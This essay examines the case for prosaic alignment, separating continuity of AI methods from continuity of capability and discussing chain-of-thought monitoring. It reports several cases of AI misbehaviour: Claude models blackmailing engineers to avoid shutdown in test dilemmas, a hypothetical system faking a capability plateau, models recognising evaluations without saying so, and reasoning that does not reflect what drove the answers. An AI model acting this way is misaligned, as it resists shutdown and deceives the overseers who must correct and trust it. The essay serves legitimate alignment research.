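# Paradigm continuity and capability continuity in the case for prosaic alignment

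## Prosaic alignment and its two assumptions

Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align future powerful AI by working on the kind of machine-learning system that exists now. The term comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2016 Christiano described how very capable AI might come from known methods, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he judged that this description fits the AI of 2026 well. Defences of this research often conflate two assumptions: that developers will build powerful AI with today's methods, and that its capability will rise without large jumps. Either could hold while the other fails, so it matters which one an argument relies on.

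### How developers build and correct an AI system

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though the system has the information that they are wrong. The plan uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases instilled by training. It treats mistakes as a different problem, such as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record of overdue maintenance.

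Nearly all the systems at issue come from deep learning. Designers set up a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and feed it an enormous number of examples. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though nobody programmed either. This makes alignment awkward, because a developer who dislikes some behaviour usually can't remove it by deleting a line of code and has to change the training.

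A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a vast amount of it. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't make its behaviour reliable. Developers then train the model with feedback, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the rest, which shifts the model towards whatever earns reward. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

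Empirical alignment work develops and tests techniques on existing models. Researchers train a model, test it, find a failure, correct the training and test again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described an example of this process. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, write that Claude 4 was the first model family on which the company ran an alignment assessment during training. The company found several faults. In fictional dilemmas, for instance, its models and those of other companies sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The shorter public version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the company then changed its safety training. It deliberately made one new set of training examples different from the test, so that the user, rather than the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking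 norms or evading oversight. The public version also reports that Claude models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in that evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

That is a large improvement on one test, for the models tested. It may or may not hold for a much stronger system. Most of the argument about prosaic alignment is about carry-over, the extent to which a technique or test result from today's models still holds for a later one.

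### "Prosaic" does not mean weak

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Prosaic AGI is human-level or stronger AGI that developers build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is theoretical or experimental research on aligning such AGI.

Both halves of that last clause have defenders. In its own theoretical programme, ARC looks for mechanistic explanations of what a neural network is doing, which researchers could use to predict how the network will behave in new conditions. Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), doubts that alignment depends on one clever idea, and wants methods that use more computation to improve intent-following, honesty and monitoring. Both programmes are prosaic because they concern networks of the present kind.

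The word "prosaic" does not specify how capable the AI is. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is concerned with broadly superhuman systems, and puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before that point at 20–30%. Google DeepMind's plan has a nearer target, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves superintelligence for later. People would still be unable to check some of that system's work unaided, so the plan relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge its outputs.

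### Which methods count as "today's"

Paradigm continuity is the assumption that developers will build powerful AI with today's broad methods. The strength of this assumption depends on how broadly one defines "methods". Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) presents the history of AI as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the design behind current language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering in 2024. A future AGI could branch off at any of these points.

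Claiming paradigm continuity is close to meaningless without specifying how broad the paradigm is. Someone who equated today's methods with the chatbot recipe of 2022 would have to say that reasoning models changed the paradigm two years later, while someone who meant deep learning would see no change. By Alexander's account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects that the first AGI may well use deep learning but will not be a language model, a forecast that fits paradigm continuity only on the broader definition. Shah and colleagues choose a very broad reading, on which scaled-up learning and search are what matter.

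### Gradual relative to what?

Capability continuity is the assumption that general capability has no large jumps relative to the inputs that produce it. The inputs are the computation, data and research effort, human or automated, that go into building AI. A jump is a gain in general capability far larger than the preceding increase in inputs would predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Because the assumption is about general capability, the sudden emergence of one skill does not refute it, but a sudden leap across all skills would.

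Forecasting capability from research inputs gives a different result than forecasting it from calendar time when inputs start to grow faster. Suppose capability has a score, research effort is the only input that varies, and every doubling of effort has so far added 10 points. Effort has been doubling yearly, so the score has risen by 10 points a year. Now AI systems take over much of the research, and effort rises tenfold in twelve months. That is about 3.3 doublings, so the trend in effort predicts a gain of about 33 points, while the yearly trend still predicts 10.

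| Year | Growth in research effort | Gain in score | Gain per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2× | 10 | 10 |
| Research is automated | 10× | 33 | 10 |
| A true jump | 2× | 33 | 33 |

The last two years look identical when progress is plotted against calendar time, each with more than three years' worth of progress, but they have little in common when it is plotted against inputs. The year of automated research is a case of acceleration, meaning faster progress per unit of calendar time. Anyone who knew how research effort was changing could have predicted it, but nobody could have predicted the other year's progress from the trend.

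Acceleration of this kind could feed itself. Shah and colleagues discuss a standard growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research input:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how far extra effort pays off. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computation, c. The research input is then I = cA, because better software means more research from the same chips. Substituting gives

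dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A exceeds 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The evidence on this is mixed. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimated ratio of λ to β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model overstates growth by leaving out the computation that experiments use, and understates it by leaving out growth in the stock of chips.

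The shape of the curve is what matters for the definition. The curve gets extremely steep, but efficiency stays exactly proportional to research input throughout, because I = cA. A plot of efficiency against computation alone would be a vertical line, because the model holds computation fixed. So a claim of continuity has to count all the inputs, including research that machines do.

Tom Davidson, for example, expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. Shah and colleagues report that, in Davidson's forecast, effective compute grows ten-thousandfold over those three years. Effective compute is computation adjusted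 upward for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times as many chips, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute rises sixfold. The measure is useful for forecasts, but it can hide a jump. If a discovery that took little research effort cut the computation needed by a factor of a thousand, effective compute would jump along with capability, and a chart of one against the other would look smooth. To see the jump, one has to look at how much research effort went into the discovery.

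Older writing often calls gradual growth "slow takeoff", and the name has caused much confusion. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), weakly expects gradual growth to take less calendar time than sharp growth, because AI contributes to AI development throughout gradual growth but contributes little until near the end of sharp growth.

### Continuity in one respect, a break in another

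*Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) compares two cliffs that look the same from a distance. One is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top, and the other is just very steep. If AI capabilities rise like the steep cliff, there would be intermediate systems, such as an AI with deceptive tendencies that is still bad at deceiving. Researchers who keep testing for deception would find the clumsy version before the competent one, and could learn from it or stop. Kulveit does not conclude that continuity makes AI safe, since people might align every individual human-level system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

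The same essay distinguishes the dimensions in which things can be continuous. One could expect AI's takeoff to be continuous but its generality to arrive in a single step. These assumptions are logically independent, but Kulveit finds that in practice researchers' assumptions about them strongly correlate. The essay's explanation is partly psychological: a person who assumes a fundamental jump in one variable easily assumes jumps in others, and soon thinks in terms of before and after. This correlation among researchers' assumptions doesn't settle whether breaks in method and leaps in capability actually occur together. For example, developers could abandon the transformer while capability climbs no faster per unit of input than before.

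A commenter on the essay asked Kulveit what use continuity would be if progress were extremely fast. In the commenter's example, a training run with a radically new learning algorithm reaches the level of a preschool child after 24 hours and superintelligence after 48, with no break in the curve. Kulveit replied that a developer with sensible oversight could notice the system approaching human level and halt the run. Another commenter objected that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about that level until it was far stronger. The case is easier to classify if capability is plotted against inputs rather than time. The second day only doubles the computation spent on the run, but it takes the system from a small child's level to beyond any human's, so this is a jump even if the hourly readings rise smoothly. Shah and colleagues also count drastic enough acceleration relative to inputs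 as a jump.

### The four combinations

Methods and capability can each develop continuously or discontinuously, which gives four cases. Writers disagree about how capability would grow under new methods. Alexander expects that if language models ever stop improving with scale, the leading companies will spend a few months trying alternatives, and growth will then continue from where it left off. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), considers AI that does not learn by imitating people, and argues that making such systems "relevant at all" is only slightly easier than making them superintelligent. One reply to Byrnes is that developers could combine the new method with language models, which would make the rise in capability more gradual.

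| Methods | Capability | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Gradual | Developers keep scaling and refining language models, and each is somewhat stronger than the last, even if new ones arrive ever faster. |
| Same | Sudden | A routine increase in computation turns a useful chatbot into a system that can do nearly all human work. |
| New | Gradual | Language models stop improving, developers switch to another design, and growth resumes from the same level at about the same rate. |
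| New | Sudden | A design unrelated to language models goes from useless to superhuman with little further effort. |

Different kinds of alignment work can depend on different assumptions. Software that reads the internal activity of transformers relies on paradigm continuity. If developers abandon the transformer, the software may become useless even if capability still rises gradually. Testing each new model for deception before anyone trains a stronger one relies on capability continuity. If capability leaps, the latest test results describe a far weaker system than the one that now exists, though the software may still run if the new system is a transformer.

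## What the original argument for prosaic alignment assumes

Christiano made the case in a November 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI alignment*, before the transformer existed. He pictured prosaic AGI as a large neural network that reproduces fast human thinking, combined with simple mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory. He concluded that aligning such a system should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. This claim about priorities needs less support than a forecast would.

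### A problem that building AGI would not solve

Christiano assumed that prosaic AGI is plausible, with a probability above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He suggested that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of possibilities. This is a guess made in hindsight, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise number.

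Christiano next assumes that developers would not learn how to align prosaic AGI just by building it. He expected them to train a superhuman version by reinforcement learning, which means training it with a numerical reward. A computer can easily calculate profit, for example, but nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward. He imagined an automated company that maximises its profit, which might sell cheaper widgets but might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. The shareholders could benefit while they controlled its hardware and its reward, and the law could restrain it while it was weak. A much more powerful system might escape both kinds of control. Developers could agree to deploy only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

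Christiano argued against waiting until prosaic AGI exists to study how to align it. By definition, prosaic AGI requires no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, so its arrival won't reveal any. Developers would learn which design worked and have a real system to experiment on, which he allowed might make alignment research several times more efficient. But in 2016 nobody could write code for the leading alignment ideas, whereas people could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning if they ran it with enough computing power.

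This premise now looks weaker than the others. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Christiano described work that partly fills the gap by basing the reward on people's judgements. People must be able to tell which of two behaviours is better, so the method doesn't by itself cover work too difficult for them to judge. Developers have also learned a good deal from real models. Anthropic, for example, found and corrected blackmail by its models in test dilemmas. If building stronger systems teaches developers a lot about aligning them, there is less reason to start alignment work years ahead, but more reason to experiment on existing systems.

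### Starting before the details are known

Alignment researchers in 2016 could not know the architecture of a future AGI or exactly how it would be trained. Christiano argued that this mattered little because the existing proposals depended only weakly on such details. He also gave a bound for the extreme case, in which each possible value of an unknown detail would require a completely different approach.

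Let p be the probability of the likeliest possibility. Researchers who bet on it do useful work with probability p and otherwise waste their time, so an hour of their work is worth p useful hours on average. If they knew the answer in advance, every hour would be useful. Advance knowledge therefore speeds up research by a factor of at most

1 / p

If the most likely possibility has a probability of 25%, knowing in advance which possibility is correct speeds up research by a factor of four. The speedup is smaller if the approaches have anything in common. If half the work remains useful when the most likely possibility turns out to be wrong, each hour of work yields 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 useful hours, and advance knowledge speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6.

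A reader of the essay asked whether the bound should use the *least* likely possibility. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities and a possibility with a 5% chance turns out to be true, only a twentieth of their effort was useful, so knowing in advance would have made them 20 times as effective. Christiano replied that he had in mind the expected value of the first unit of effort, which researchers would spend on the most likely possibility. He agreed that unlucky researchers might achieve far less than if they had known what to work on.

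The bound therefore applies to the average amount of useful work. A field that works on a single possibility with a 25% chance of being right will produce nothing useful three times out of four. If there are four equally likely possibilities, it can instead give each a quarter of its effort, which guarantees that a quarter of the work is useful and leaves the average unchanged. The bound also assumes that at least one possibility is reasonably probable and specific enough to work on. Christiano thought the details most likely to be critical were large-scale choices of architecture, and that there were relatively few of those.

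### Early arrival and carry-over

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because an extra hour helps more when few people have worked on the problem. He also thought prosaic AGI was much more likely if AI arrives soon. Together, these points give prosaic AGI more weight in a research plan than its probability alone would.

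Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives soon, and that it is prosaic with probability 50% if it does and 10% if it comes later. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. If work for the early case counts ten times as much as work for the late case, the early case has a weight of 2 and the late case 0.8. Prosaic AGI then accounts for 1.08 of the total weight of 2.8, or 39%. A planner with these beliefs should treat prosaic AGI as though it were more than twice as likely as it is.

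The last premise is that work on prosaic alignment would still be useful if AGI is not prosaic. Christiano thought the developers of such an AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, and so would face the alignment problems those techniques cause. He also thought that working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who are sure that at least one major change in thinking about AI is still to come.

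If p is now the chance of prosaic AGI, and c is the share of the work's value that survives when AGI is not prosaic, the expected value of a unit of work is

p + (1 − p) · c

on a scale where 1 is its value if AGI is certain to be prosaic. The table is an illustration with invented inputs, and it leaves out the extra weight for early arrival.

| Chance of prosaic AGI | No carry-over | 25% carry-over | 50% carry-over |
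|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Someone who gives prosaic AGI a 10% chance but expects half the alignment work to carry over to other kinds of AGI should value the research slightly more than someone who gives it a 50% chance and expects nothing to carry over. A sceptic who wants to dismiss the research therefore has to argue against carry-over as well as against today's methods leading to AGI. If prosaic AGI is 90% likely, carry-over makes very little difference. These estimates leave out the research's chance of success and what the same people could achieve by working on something else.

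The argument thus needs paradigm continuity only to be a serious possibility, even if "today's methods" broadly means learning algorithms with a great deal of computation and data. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a later forum post, also describes the approach conditionally, as the view that current methods *might* be enough for human-level AGI within about two decades, and that people had better be prepared if so.

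### Where speed comes in

None of the essay's premises are about how smoothly capability will rise. Christiano mentions speed when he lists circumstances that would make the agreement to deploy only restricted systems more dangerous. These include surprisingly rapid progress and a large "hardware overhang", which is computing power that existing software can't fully exploit but better software could suddenly put to use. He doesn't distinguish acceleration from a jump, and his description would fit either.

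Christiano also considered an abrupt arrival, in which prosaic AGI appeared tomorrow. People would have to rely on restricted systems, and would be tempted to cheat, until they completed an alignment research programme. He thought this would probably be OK but would carry an unreasonably high chance of really bad outcomes. Work done beforehand would shorten the dangerous period. So someone who expects a sudden jump can accept the whole argument, provided that the system that makes the jump might be prosaic.

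The work Christiano had in mind in 2016 doesn't seem to need gradual growth in AI capabilities to make progress. He thought researchers needed good ideas before they would even know which experiments to run, so his plan did not depend on testing a long series of steadily stronger systems. A programme that relies on testing and correction depends more on gradual growth. In the interview with Filan, Christiano said that all the alignment plans have "some question marks", where people hope that experience with AI systems will show them how to adapt. He also suggested that the loss of empirical feedback might matter more in a very sudden takeoff than the size of the project where it happens.

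### The objection that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned

Christiano reports a more basic objection from some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed that the most likely route to aligned AI was a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that the world would be in serious trouble if it built AGI without one. On this view, research on aligning prosaic AGI would not help even if prosaic AGI were built.

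One of Christiano's two replies is that nobody should be confident that the problem can't be solved, because such a claim has to cover every possible way of solving it. He compares it to the claim that nobody can break into a certain computer system. The comparison is fair, but people who expect a solution face a similar difficulty, because calling a powerful AI aligned is a claim about every situation it might encounter. Christiano's reply is a reason not to be certain that alignment is infeasible, but it gives little reason to think alignment is feasible.

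The other reply is stronger. If prosaic AGI can't be aligned, people need to know that before they build it, because they could not quickly catch up on alignment afterwards and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence of infeasibility before they moved seriously towards another approach. Research on the problem could therefore be valuable whether it found a way to align prosaic AGI or showed that this was infeasible. But it may do neither, since a string of failed proposals is only weak evidence that every proposal must fail.

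Yudkowsky's published criticism from this period is more specific than the general claim. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he examined Christiano's own scheme, which uses many copies of a weaker, trusted system to help train a stronger one. He could see no concrete and consistent set-up in which the whole scheme works, and thought that Christiano's answers to some of his objections made other difficulties worse. If he was right, that scheme fails, but others might not. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares proposals for aligning AI under the current machine-learning paradigm. Hubinger was then a research fellow at MIRI, so at least one person there thought such proposals worth comparing systematically. In a forum discussion, *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a more optimistic participant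 admitted to answering a "stereotyped caricature" of MIRI's position because people there said so little about their views, which makes it hard to judge the objection in its strongest form.

Some of the disagreement was about how to do research. Christiano told Filan that he would rather work on a concrete alignment problem until he needs a better theory of something like optimisation, because he would then know what the theory has to do. He didn't think starting with the theory was crazy, but he thought it was harder when researchers can't state what they want from it.

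### How gradual growth joined the argument

Christiano defended gradual growth separately in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where he argued for a slow takeoff, chiefly because people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the real thing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the later debate, describes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The test depends on how quickly growth accelerates in calendar time, so growth could accelerate fast enough to fail it without any sudden jump.

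The AI Alignment Forum republished Christiano's 2016 essay in November 2018, nine months after his *Takeoff speeds* appeared. Yudkowsky opposed both arguments, rejecting Christiano's alignment scheme and expecting a much faster takeoff. People who followed the debate saw prosaic alignment and gradual growth defended together, which may help explain the correlation Kulveit noticed among researchers' assumptions.

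Christiano was never certain of gradual growth. Alexander was surprised to learn that the "holder of the gradualist torch" still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In a discussion titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano later raised this to 40–50%, but almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary of his definition. He put the more abrupt scenarios below 10%. If his case for prosaic alignment had required a slow takeoff in this sense, he would have given its premise not much better than even odds of being true.

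By 2025 the two assumptions had become hard to tell apart. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come suddenly and from a different kind of AI, estimated that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance, including almost everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see language models as being on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. This view combines an assumption about methods, that language models will lead to superintelligence, with one about capability, that it will grow smoothly. He based the figure on his impression rather than a survey, though as a small check he scrolled through the Alignment Forum and passed 20 posts before finding one that was neither about today's language models nor based on the assumption that they would scale continuously to superintelligence.

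Byrnes added that many of these people readily grant, if asked, that AI methods may change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as though no such change will happen. In the first reply to his essay, a commenter who expects a slower takeoff again separated the assumptions, pointing out that many of the arguments in *Takeoff speeds* apply just as well to AI that is not a language model.

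## What stays usable if AI methods stay the same

Paradigm continuity keeps alignment techniques applicable. A technique developed on one model carries over to a later model only if the later model still has the features the technique needs. Testing a model's behaviour requires only that it produce outputs, but reading its reasoning requires that it write that reasoning in a language people know.

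### What five techniques need

Training on feedback needs a system whose behaviour changes when developers reward or correct it. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes two main approaches. One rewards the model for actions that fit a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This can be very effective in the average case but depends on how many kinds of situation the judging covered. The other builds on what the model learned from its initial training text, for example by adding texts that encourage aligned behaviour. This needs a model that learned from a great deal of human writing. Its effect also tends to wear off if developers then train the model hard on difficult objectives, because the model can learn to adapt good-sounding reasoning to serve the goal.

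Amplified oversight requires outputs that people can judge with AI help, and a training process that can use those judgements. Shah and colleagues expect the judgements to require a lot of resources and to cover only the kinds of action that come up in training. They therefore add robust training, which involves finding cases where the model fails, and monitoring, in which a system that takes little compute to run checks everything and sends the most suspicious cases for full oversight. Monitoring would still work on a system that developers could not train.

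Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, needs access to the network's internal states and some idea of their form. A language model processes information as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic tool that translates these vectors into English. One module writes a description of a vector, another tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match, although a close match doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The same approach might work for any network that computes with vectors, as long as researchers can record them.

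Reading a model's reasoning has more requirements than the other techniques. The model has to reason in a human language, and it has to need the written reasoning to do its task. If it can do the task without writing anything down, finding no problems in its written reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Behavioural testing needs only inputs and outputs, so it would work on any system. Its weakness is that a model may recognise the test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario without mentioning in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But Anthropic's translations of the model's internal states included phrases about a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. Across 16 evaluations, the translations showed test recognition above 5% in ten, while recognition in the written reasoning stayed near zero in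 most. Interpreting behavioural tests may therefore require reading a model's internal states, a technique less likely to survive a change in AI methods.

The table compares these needs with four possible changes of method. The entries are inferences from the needs, not experimental results.

| Technique | What it needs | Another kind of network replaces the transformer | Models reason in internal vectors | A brain-like learning algorithm replaces current training | Programmers build a system with almost no learning |
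|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | A system that reward or correction can change | Survives | Survives | Probably survives, but the system may keep changing in use | Fails |
| Amplified oversight | Outputs people can judge with AI help, and training that can use the judgements | Survives | Survives, with less evidence for the judges | Probably survives | Only the judging survives |
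| Interpretability | Access to internal states of a known kind | Survives once researchers rebuild some tools | Survives, with much more to decode | Needs new tools | Needs different methods |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in human language that the model depends on | Survives if the new network also reasons in text | Fails for whatever the model no longer writes down | Survives only if the system reasons in text | Survives only if the system writes out its steps |
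| Behavioural testing | Inputs and outputs | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

### Google DeepMind's assumption

Shah and colleagues assume that, for the foreseeable future, the current paradigm will remain the main way to make AI more capable, partly because nobody can plan against a risk without some model of how the technology will develop. They also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers could quickly add to existing training.

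They define the paradigm as developers scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and finding new algorithms that make the process more efficient. The definition also covers the tools around a model, including software that turns a language model into an agent.

The assumption could be wrong in two ways. Progress could slow to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, or a new paradigm could replace the current one. Shah and colleagues make three claims against a stall:

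- Growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven AI progress so far.
- All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for about five years.
- This growth will continue to produce meaningful gains in capability.

The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given language-model result about every eight months. If both trends hold, effective compute, which combines the two, grows about elevenfold a year. The paper cites a study by the research group Epoch, which expected that none of four possible limits (electricity, chips, data and processing speed) would prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation. The claim about future gains is less certain, and the paper says only that the balance of evidence gives it reasonable support.

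Another three claims are about rival paradigms:

- The current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and investment.
- Continued progress within it reduces the incentive to invest in alternatives.
- There is little evidence of a mature alternative that shows similar promise.

The paper concedes that rising costs could push investors towards cheaper alternatives, and that history contains many paradigm shifts.

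Being wrong about the paradigm would be much worse than being wrong about continued progress. If progress stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also shrinks, and Google DeepMind says its plan would fail "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and the company will have to reconsider its whole approach.

The graceful case is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stall would remove one of the paper's own reasons to expect that current methods won't be replaced. If continued progress discourages investment in alternatives, a lack of progress should encourage it, so somebody might develop the new paradigm during the stall. As of late 2026 there is little sign of a stall. Pachocki writes that, over a span of several years, AI is still becoming more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers.

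### How much the definition excludes

The paper gives two examples of paradigms that would violate its assumption: systems that make minimal use of learning, and emulated people (human minds copied into software). In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who mainly contributed the paper's section on assumptions, told Filan that abandoning the transformer would not violate the assumption. Evolutionary search, which can improve a system without calculating which adjustments would help, would also fit the assumption. When Filan asked for something closer to current methods that would still violate it, Albanie suggested highly logical systems built without learning or search, and said it was quite difficult to come up with good examples.

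A learning algorithm modelled on the brain, the kind of change Byrnes expects, would learn from data and presumably do better with more computation, so the current paradigm would have continued by the paper's definition. But the new system might not learn from human writing or reason in text, and its internal states might be nothing like those today's interpretability tools can read.

The plan is narrower than the assumption behind it. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues say they focus on foundation models (large general-purpose models) and on capabilities learned by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's connections. A brain-like system could therefore satisfy the assumption and still fall outside the plan. They promise to rethink their approach if the paradigm changes, but someone who applied their definition literally could watch the whole field switch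 to brain-like learning and see no reason to rethink anything.

The arguments about investment don't close this gap either. They imply that developers are unlikely to abandon large-scale computing, but a new learning algorithm might run on the same chips, and the same companies might be the first to adopt it.

Albanie acknowledged a similar problem when Filan described an AI that makes decisions by the rules of probability and improves with more computation, which Filan thought might count as continuity. Albanie replied that such an AI would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of parts of the plan, which is closely tied to machine-learning ideas about how a model receives its training signal. Filan pointed out that oversight could still work there, because each human judgement would give the system information about what people want. This agrees with the table, where amplified oversight stays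 usable under more changes than interpretability does.

Filan also described the trade-off in choosing a definition. A more specific assumption justifies more research directions, but it is harder to believe. He mentioned Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If a paradigm has survived n years, and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives the chance that it survives another k years as

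(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

The table applies this to three definitions of the paradigm, counting from the approximate dates in Alexander's family tree to 2026.

| Definition of the paradigm | Years so far | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, from 2010 | 16 | 77% |
| The transformer, from 2017 | 9 | 67% |
| Models that write out their reasoning, from 2024 | 2 | 38% |

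The rule ignores everything people know about AI, so these aren't serious forecasts. Still, the long record of deep learning doesn't justify confidence that a technique needing written reasoning will stay usable.

### A weaker requirement

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relies on the paradigm even less. He wrote in reply to Byrnes that most of his work makes no strong assumptions about the paradigm except that AIs are trainable, though he does assume a relatively slow takeoff. If AGI arrives before 2035, he put the chance that language models would basically scale to AGI, or to the full automation of AI research, at about 65%. By that estimate, research that applied only to language models would have about a one-in-three chance of addressing the wrong kind of system.

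Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how much it matters for alignment that a system can be trained. One of their examples is MuZero, a 2019 system that learned to play games through reinforcement learning. Greenblatt expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to transfer between AGI built in that style and AGI built from language models. He names training on human feedback, interpretability, and control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do). Byrnes considers the two kinds of system wildly different from an alignment perspective.

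They could both be right, because a technique can remain applicable but work much worse. Developers could reward a MuZero-style system for good behaviour, but it wouldn't have learned human principles from a large amount of text, so they couldn't use the approach that builds on that learning. They would also have no written reasoning to read.

Greenblatt himself seems to value more than trainability. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had changed the architecture of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra was still a trainable transformer, but according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), Greenblatt said the change, if the report was true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

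### When models write less of their reasoning down

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. Researchers call this written working the chain of thought. Developers introduced it to make models more capable, but it also lets people read the intermediate results.

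OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring models' chains of thought. Pachocki explains that if developers reward only the result of the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas in that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Researchers knew early on that chain-of-thought monitorability might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Shah and Greenblatt, warned that it may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that, for its approach to work, the most advanced AIs have to "keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". Developers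 would also have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

The reported change to Astra is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that such a model can run its input through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. A network of 100 layers that looped 64 times would pass its input through 6,400 layers before writing a word. Astra loops less than that. According to Hashim, Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

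Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. Most, but not all, of the decline disappears when Astra writes at greater length. In one set of health questions, a change testers made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change.

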